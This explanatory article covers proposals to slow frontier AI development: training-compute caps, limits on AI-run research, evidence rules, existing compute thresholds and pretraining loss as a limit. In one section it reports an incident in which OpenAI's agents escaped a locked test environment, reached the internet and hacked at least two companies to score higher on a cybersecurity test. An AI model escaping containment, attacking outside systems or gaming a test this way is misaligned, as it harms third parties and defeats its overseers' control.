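# Three ways to slow frontier AI: limits on training runs, limits on AI-run research, and evidence before deployment

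## Three ways to slow AI development, and where each one applies

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest general ability reached so far. Slowing frontier AI means developing these models more slowly than the companies building them otherwise could. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In July 2026, senior people at all four signed a public letter asking the US government to help create the means to slow down.

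Supporters mostly call this "pacing", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of options from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when models above a given level of ability are created in a given country. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) instead uses the word to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed while companies keep deploying AI.

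The proposals also differ in what they restrict. A training cap limits the amount of computation used to train a model. A research limit restricts work to make models more capable, especially when AI does that work. An evidence rule requires a company to show that a model is safe before anyone uses or releases it.

### One model from experiment to customer

To develop a model, researchers first try new designs, data and training methods on small models, keep what works and settle on a recipe. They then carry out the training run, the computation that produces or substantially changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input). They usually measure a run's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, written FLOP.

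A training run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the company gives the model tasks, such as repairing software, and rewards it for succeeding. A training cap applies before the run starts. Engineers can estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of data, and if the estimate exceeds the cap, the company is not allowed to begin the run.

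Before releasing a finished model, a company usually has its staff use it to write code, set up experiments and read the results. (Running a trained model, for staff or for customers, is called inference.) This internal use has become a large part of how companies build the next model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as they did from 2021 to 2025.

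Internal use therefore leads back to the experiments at the start. If AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Noah Smith, the economics writer who introduced the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, thinks the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb this use of AI.

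A research limit applies at both ends of that loop, to the experiments and to internal use. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares its two main forms. A research-compute cap restricts how much research a company can do by limiting the share of its compute that may go to capabilities research, meaning work that makes present or future models more capable. A waiting period restricts which models can help with that research, because the company may not use a new model to make future models more capable until a set time after training.

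The company then releases the model, either by giving customers access through an app or a programming interface or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. An evidence rule applies at this point, or earlier, before internal use. The company has to supply test results, audits or a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough for the proposed use. The three rules largely don't cover customers' use of the model after release.

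The stage at which a rule applies matters a good deal, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the two was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that two models took part: the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule requiring evidence only before public release would not have covered the prototype. A waiting period might have missed it too, because the agents were taking a test, not designing a successor. Of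 the rules above, requiring evidence before internal use most clearly fits such a case, but only if testing counts as use.

### An input, an activity and a condition

Suppose a company has just finished model A and plans a model B, with a training run twice as large. Under a training cap set at the size of A's run, the company cannot train B at that size, but it can use A to look for methods that get more ability out of the same compute. Under a waiting period, the company can train B at full size, but A cannot help until the period ends, so people have to work with an older model. Under an evidence rule that covers only release, the company can train B at full size with A's help, but customers cannot use B until the company provides the required evidence.

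A cap on training runs limits the compute used to train a model. To enforce it, an inspector needs to know how many operations a run used, but not what the model is for. Models can still improve under a fixed cap, because better methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency, the ability that a given amount of compute yields.

The waiting period limits what a model may be used for. The same model on the same chips is allowed to answer a customer's chemistry question but not to design its own successor, so an inspector has to find out what a computation is for. AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, and considers this feasible "with some iteration".

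An evidence rule sets a condition for deployment, so the delay it causes has no fixed length. A company with convincing evidence on the day training ends might lose no time. If nobody knows how to produce convincing evidence for a certain kind of model, the wait has no end date. It is hard to say in advance whether an evidence rule will slow AI at all, because that depends on how high the standard is and how fast the science of testing advances.

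AI Futures Project lists other places where a government could intervene: the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the incentive to do research, which would shrink if companies had to publish everything they found.

### Leicht's input limits, safety gates and speed limits

A different division has had some influence on the debate. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, a November essay in an AI policy newsletter, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and distinguished three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates are standards that a company must meet before it develops further. Speed limits cap the amount of progress allowed in a given time. Leicht wants all three, combined in sequence.

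Leicht sorts by how the brake works, while the division into training, research and evidence sorts by what the brake touches. The two line up only in part:

| Rule | Where it applies | Nearest type in Leicht's division |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Before the training run | Input limit |
| Research-compute cap | Experiments, training and internal use | Input limit |
| Waiting period | Internal use | Speed limit, loosely |
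| Evidence before internal use | Between training and the company's own use | Safety gate |
| Evidence before release | Between internal use and customers | Safety gate, in part |

A training cap is an input limit. Research limits are either caps on research compute or waiting periods. A cap on research compute is also an input limit, and it overlaps with a training cap because AI Futures Project counts training runs as part of capabilities research, along with experiments and running AI models. A waiting period doesn't limit the amount of compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls his version a speed limit, but it sets no maximum on progress because people working with an earlier model may go as fast as they can. A strict speed limit would need a measure of AI ability and a permitted rate of increase.

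Evidence rules also fit only loosely with Leicht's gates, which block further development. A rule that only holds back release lets development continue, so a company could in principle train two more generations of models while it waits for permission to sell the first.

### Slowing, pausing and ordinary safety regulation

A pause stops frontier models from improving for a time, while slowing lets them keep improving at a lower rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Leicht thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because development would resume later from a worse position.

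The same rule can either slow AI development or pause it. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers. With a 70% minimum, companies can still do research, but less of it. With a 100% minimum, they cannot train anything, so the rule becomes a pause, which the group would accept as a stopgap until better rules were ready. A company can also pause temporarily on its own. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in forced the company to halt its model training.

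Ordinary safety regulation differs from these three approaches. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had until then been asking for transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data collection on how AI affects jobs. None of these measures sets a pace for the companies it protects or oversees. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities: building a given level of AI safely, judging how risky it is, and holding development back when safety requires it, which he calls "capability restraint". Most safety law serves the first two. Training caps and research limits are forms of restraint, and a rule requiring evidence before deployment is a safety law that may become a restraint when the evidence is missing.

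Leicht points out that someone who dislikes detailed safety requirements might still favour slower frontier development, because society would have more time to adapt and governments would have less reason to crack down. The two views seem logically compatible, though it is less clear how many people hold both.

### From the July letter to the November essay

People had been publicly discussing a pause since an open letter in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because models could not act coherently in the world and there was little to learn from studying them. That had changed by the summer of 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face made the change clear to people inside the companies.

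The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the methods and institutions that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By August 2 the letter had 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

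The letter asked for tools to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The letter names no mechanism, although the word "automated" suggests that its drafters were thinking more about automated research than about the size of training runs. OpenAI as a company supported developing tools to slow AI, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

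Amodei went further in September. In the first essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one at OpenAI could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

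On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not slow AI development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

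In November the proposals became more definite. Leicht's essay came out on November 18. The same day, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) set out a detailed plan to move compute away from capabilities research. On November 30, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejected stopping or pausing as both infeasible and undesirable and outlined a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic also adopted a short waiting period of its own and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

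### Reasons for and against

The main reasons that supporters give for slowing down are these:

- Automated research may raise the ability of AI models faster than people can learn to understand or control them, which is the central fear in *Pacing the Frontier*.
- Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, as Ord argues.
- Researchers could put the time to good use, since Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work (making models reliably do what their developers intend) would greatly reduce the danger.
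- Laws and defences need time as well, and Leicht notes that passing a bill can take longer than a model generation lasts.
- If restraint ever proves necessary for survival, a society that has not built the brakes has no plan, a point that *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presses hard.
- Many people have more everyday worries, such as jobs and inequality, and josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

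Opponents and doubters answer with these:

- A company or country that slows down alone may simply hand the lead to a less careful rival, and for American policymakers the rival that matters most is China.
- Every delay also postpones benefits such as new medical treatments, a cost that Amodei grants.
- The calls may serve the companies' own interests, a suspicion that Scientific American reported after Anthropic raised the alarm within days of filing confidentially to sell shares to the public.
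- Other governments may refuse to join, and China has already dismissed the campaign as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.
- The machinery may not exist yet: Leicht, who wants governments to prepare for pacing, finds most methods almost unworkable today, whereas AI Futures Project think Washington could impose a crude version with hardly any preparation.

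## Capping the size of a training run

The European Union, California and New York already have laws that measure the size of a training run in computing operations, though none of them forbids a run for being too large. A legislature could turn one of these measurements into a cap with a fairly short amendment. How much a cap would slow AI development depends on which operations count toward it and how quickly companies learn to get more capability from each operation.

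### Counting the operations

For pretraining, engineers use a simple approximation:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. N can be smaller than the model's total number of parameters because many large models consist of parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

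A model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 3 × 10¹³ tokens of data would therefore need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector who doesn't know the model's design can start from the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the length of the run. The European Commission (2025) includes both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the hardware method in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers, perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days.

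The number format matters because chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. If a rule counted every operation as its 16-bit equivalent, a company could fit more training under the same cap by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. MIRI's draft prevents this by using either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw count, whichever is higher.

The 6ND formula covers little besides pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model produces long attempts at a task before it learns from them, and the formula leaves out the compute used to produce those attempts. It also leaves out the compute a second model uses to write synthetic training data, and the failed runs and small experiments that led to the final training recipe. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, so it benefits from a huge training run that isn't counted in its own total.

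Lawmakers have closed some of these gaps. California's SB 53 counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). The EU count also includes compute used to generate synthetic data (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). For a distilled model, the EU also counts the compute of the model it learned from (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Legislators have since amended the act, and the definition in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)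 mentions only the number of operations. Failed runs are harder to count because these rules start from a finished model, and a failed run contributes nothing to its weights.

### Thresholds that trigger duties, and one that forbids

Under existing law, a company that crosses a compute threshold has to file reports, run tests or publish documents, but it may still train the model. MIRI's draft would make training runs above its main threshold illegal.

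| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP per model, or a data centre capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, lower line | 10²³ FLOP | Basic duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, upper line | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with notification, evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports |
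| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties, with more for developers above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties from January 1, 2027, with the same revenue line |
| MIRI draft, monitored runs | 10²² FLOP | Advance report and approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| MIRI draft, further training of a finished model | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition |
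| MIRI draft, any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |

The 3.6 × 10²⁵ run from the example would fall in the EU's upper tier, below both American state thresholds, and would be 36 times MIRI's cap.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Both state laws then used the same figure of 10²⁶. New York originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the start date. Firms that only use or build on other companies' models don't count as frontier developers under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

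The EU uses its lower threshold to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission's working paper proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but the final guidelines use 10²³ for models that generate language, images or video. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold of 10²⁵, or of expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It can then contest the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk.

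European lawmakers amended the act in May 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Enforcement against makers of general-purpose models still began on August 2. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The 10²⁵ threshold only determines who is subject to these powers.

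MIRI's draft follows earlier proposals such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of total compute. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

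### Why compute is attractive to regulate

A cap is attractive mainly because a large run is hard to hide. In a 2025 interview for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year, so it would have had to use around half of them for three months while still needing chips to serve customers and run experiments. Only one data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, seemed large enough to do such a run on its own.

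The table scales up MIRI's figures for 16 chips to show what other runs require. It assumes a run of 100 days, the same efficient use of H100s, and MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. The last column gives the MIRI researchers' view of how easily governments could find a data centre of roughly that size.

| Training run | H100 chips for 100 days | Price of the chips | Ease of finding them |
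|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 120,000 | $3.7 billion | Easy |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 12,000 | $370 million | Probably fairly easy |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,200 | $37 million | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 120 | $3.7 million | Close to the size at which it becomes quite difficult |

You's estimate for 10²⁷ is higher because the table uses optimistic assumptions about chip performance. Even so, an inspector has to watch only a few very rich companies at 10²⁶ and above, while the hardware for a 10²⁴ run costs less than many office buildings.

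Another advantage of limiting compute is that developers know how much a training run will use before it starts. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they don't think anyone can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A number of operations is also easier to write into a treaty than a description of dangerous behaviour. Scher and colleagues compare their cap to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For domestic regulation, Caputo argues that when ability depends on scale, a compute threshold keeps the burden on the few companies best able to bear it and away from ordinary users.

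All of this assumes that the most capable models come from the largest runs. Caputo doubted this in 2025, when companies were getting better results from reasoning methods than from larger pretraining runs. GPT-5 was an early example. Epoch AI estimates that it used less pretraining compute than the model before it.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December

Companies usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed some information about Anthropic's on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about using pretraining loss to set limits. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source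 of the recent growth in ability, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can on its own miss very capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their figures. The proposal concerns developers' duties, and Anthropic has not asked for a ban on runs above 10²⁵.

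The disclosure nearly defeats the case for a cap at 10²⁶, since that cap would have left most of the year's Claude releases untouched. It does less damage to the general idea of a cap. "Most" allows for exceptions, as the commenter Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 used around 3 × 10²⁶, and the newest training methods might reduce the compute needed for a model of that level to about 10²⁶. If that guess is right, a cap at 10²⁶ would have stopped Fable 5.0 when it was trained, but would hardly stop its developers from building an equally capable model now.

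backslashN was more worried about enforcement. If a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ operations, then a group with some 12,000 H100s could train one in about 100 days, and international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters have less time than their designers assumed. A second commenter drew the same lesson for Plan A, one such proposal: secret projects would be easier than its designers had expected, so a pause could not last as long.

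### How a fixed cap erodes

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute it takes to reach the same result in different years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, the best-known image recognition model of 2012, with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a faster estimate for image recognition, with the compute required halving every nine months.

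Language models are harder to track because most tests stop being useful within a year or two, once the best models score close to full marks. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one scale of ability, and then fitted the equation

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models and got an average of 0.168. Models within a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size, so differences in their ability reflect compute. With k fixed, they found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

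Estimates from individual model families range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The figure is about twentyfold for LLaMA 3.1 alone and about fourfold for LLaMA 2, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Sixfold is a reasonable central estimate, but any treaty should be designed to work even if the true figure is tenfold.

Suppose the best existing models took 10²⁶ operations, and a government now limits new runs to 10²⁵. After T years, a run of 10²⁵ will achieve what 10²⁵ × 6ᵀ achieves today. The capped companies draw level with today's frontier when 6ᵀ = 10:

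T = log 10 / log 6 = 1 / 0.778 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

A cap a hundred times below the frontier doubles the wait to about 31 months. The answer changes a lot with the assumed rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time to make up a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 53 months |
| 3-fold | The historical trend that Scher and colleagues use | 25 months |
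| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, looking only at models with the best methods | 13 months |
| 60-fold | A contested estimate for catching up with earlier models | 7 months |

The last row comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, and even a sympathetic commenter there thought the estimate was too high. It may still be a useful warning, because a company trying to match an existing model has an easier job than the company that built it first, especially if it can train on the older model's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their sample, so their sixfold figure leaves out most of this help.

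The 15 months also depend on what companies may do with the models they already have. If they can keep training a 10²⁶ model, the most capable models will keep improving. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ on further training, and counts all training of models that predate the agreement as further training.

After the first 15 months, progress resumes at a lower rate. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With compute held constant, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year. A fixed cap would therefore cut the rate of improvement by a little less than half, and the delay would keep growing. An ability that companies would otherwise reach in one year would take them about three, because at 0.3 units a year they would have to recover the 0.39 units lost to the tenfold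 cut in compute and then gain another 0.55. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have accounted for most recent progress, a cap would slow improvement by less than this.

The sixfold rate may itself change under a cap. Many improvements work best at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Companies confined to small runs would miss part of such gains, so a low cap might erode more slowly than a high one. But McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A capped company would also have spare chips for experiments, unless another rule limits its total research compute. The speedup looks larger to me than the slowdown,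 though the public evidence doesn't settle it.

### Lowering the cap every year

The obvious way to offset this erosion is to lower the cap as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold each year, holding ability constant would require cutting a cap of 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two, and the cap would fall below 10²² before the end of the fourth year. With threefold yearly gains, it would take a little over six years to reach 10²².

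MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. The harder problem is who the cap would restrict as it is lowered.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would restrict far more than the richest companies. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. They allow exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles, so they probably expect some useful, specialised training to exceed the cap too.

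A cap at 10²³ FLOP would catch small general-purpose models. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute, according to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). Under the 6ND formula, that amount of data is about 17 trillion tokens. The cap would also be much harder to enforce at this level. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored on the grounds that they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would reach 10²³ in 73 days.

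At 10²², a single H100 could break the cap in about four months. The cap would cover work that a university group or a small company can afford, and inspectors would have to look for individual chips. A compute cap would therefore probably stop applying only to frontier AI somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²³. Below that, it would need so many exemptions that officials would in effect be licensing ordinary research.

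A threshold that only triggers duties can be set lower, because a company caught by mistake just has extra paperwork. Under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### Counting more of the work

A second reply is to count the compute used in every stage that adds to a model's ability. This stops a company from staying under the cap by keeping pretraining small and moving most of its compute into reinforcement learning. But it would not have brought the 2026 Claude models over the 10²⁶ line, because Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, as McCandlish confirmed, according to backslashN.

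Counting a large model's compute toward the models trained on its output requires more bookkeeping and produces some odd results. If one large model writes training data for ten small ones, the regulator has to decide whether to divide its compute among them or count the full amount toward each. Counting a teacher model's whole training run toward a distilled model closes a loophole, but it can put a small model in the same class as the large one it learned from. That is a nuisance if the law requires only documents, but a prohibition could rule out the efficient small versions that many businesses use.

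A company can improve a model without changing its weights by giving it more time to think, better tools or better instructions. Even a full count of training computation misses these gains, and MIRI's definition of training methods explicitly excludes techniques such as prompting. If the total included the computation used for all of these improvements, ordinary use of the model would also count toward the cap.

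### Restricting the methods themselves

The remaining reply is to slow the improvement in methods, either by limiting what researchers may publish or, as MIRI's draft does, by restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own. An inspector who had planned for threefold gains a year would have lost nearly two years of margin at once.

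They would enforce the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Outside researchers would lose access to methods they need to check companies' claims, and governments would have to decide which results in a very broad field are too useful to share.

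Limits on publication alone are milder, but the company that makes a discovery can keep using it under the cap while everyone else falls behind. Plan A instead requires developers to share their algorithmic advances publicly, which removes much of the reward for racing ahead in secret. According to backslashN, this was supposed to be safe because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use the advances. However, monitors have to watch more clusters as the compute needed for a frontier model falls.

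## Setting limits by measured ability instead of compute

A compute cap weakens as training methods improve because it limits the compute used to train a model rather than the model's ability. Governments or companies could instead agree to stop at a certain level of ability, however little compute it took to get there. Better algorithms would then bring a company to the limit sooner. It is difficult to find a number that tracks ability well enough to use in a rule. In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether pretraining loss is such a number.

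### Pretraining loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is high if it gave little probability to the tokens that actually came. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each word after the first, take the probability the model gave it, find the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. With invented probabilities for two models, the sum looks like this:

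| Next word | Weaker model's probability | Negative log | Stronger model's probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 8% | 2.53 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 5% | 3.00 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.61 | | 2.07 |

Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is about 14 for the weaker model and 8 for the stronger one. A perplexity of 14 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely words.

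Computer code is more predictable than conversation, so losses on code are lower. On its own code, OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.91 to 40%.

There is some evidence that these seemingly small differences matter. Du and colleagues (2024) trained language models of several sizes and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size or the amount of data they were trained on. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, after which they began to improve. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, a company could avoid them by keeping its models' loss above the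 value at which those abilities start to appear.

### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist argued for such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22 (Pachocki, 2026). He describes AI development as mostly training a very good predictor, with other techniques "harnessing" the intelligence this produces. He proposed that companies compare their models' losses and base shared safety standards on them. In Kaplan's summary, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

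In Leicht's terms, this is a safety gate. For instance, a company might agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 until its monitoring system could catch a set share of planted misbehaviour. The rule therefore requires measuring both ability and oversight, and there is no standard unit for oversight.

It is also hard to know where to set the limit. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI found that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The mathematical ability was visible only after the model reached that loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the race to build more powerful AI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 is a guess about what models could do below that loss, though arguably a better-informed guess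 than a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

Some people who study pacing welcomed the proposal. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, as calling perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit. Cotra's colleague Tenobrus wasn't sure it was the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the acceleration.

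### How fast OpenAI's loss has been falling

OpenAI released losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It tested the base version of each model, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. A company at 0.76 would reach a limit of 0.70 in nearly three years at the earlier rate and in under five months at the later rate.

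With so few models, the estimate depends a good deal on how one draws the lines. METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

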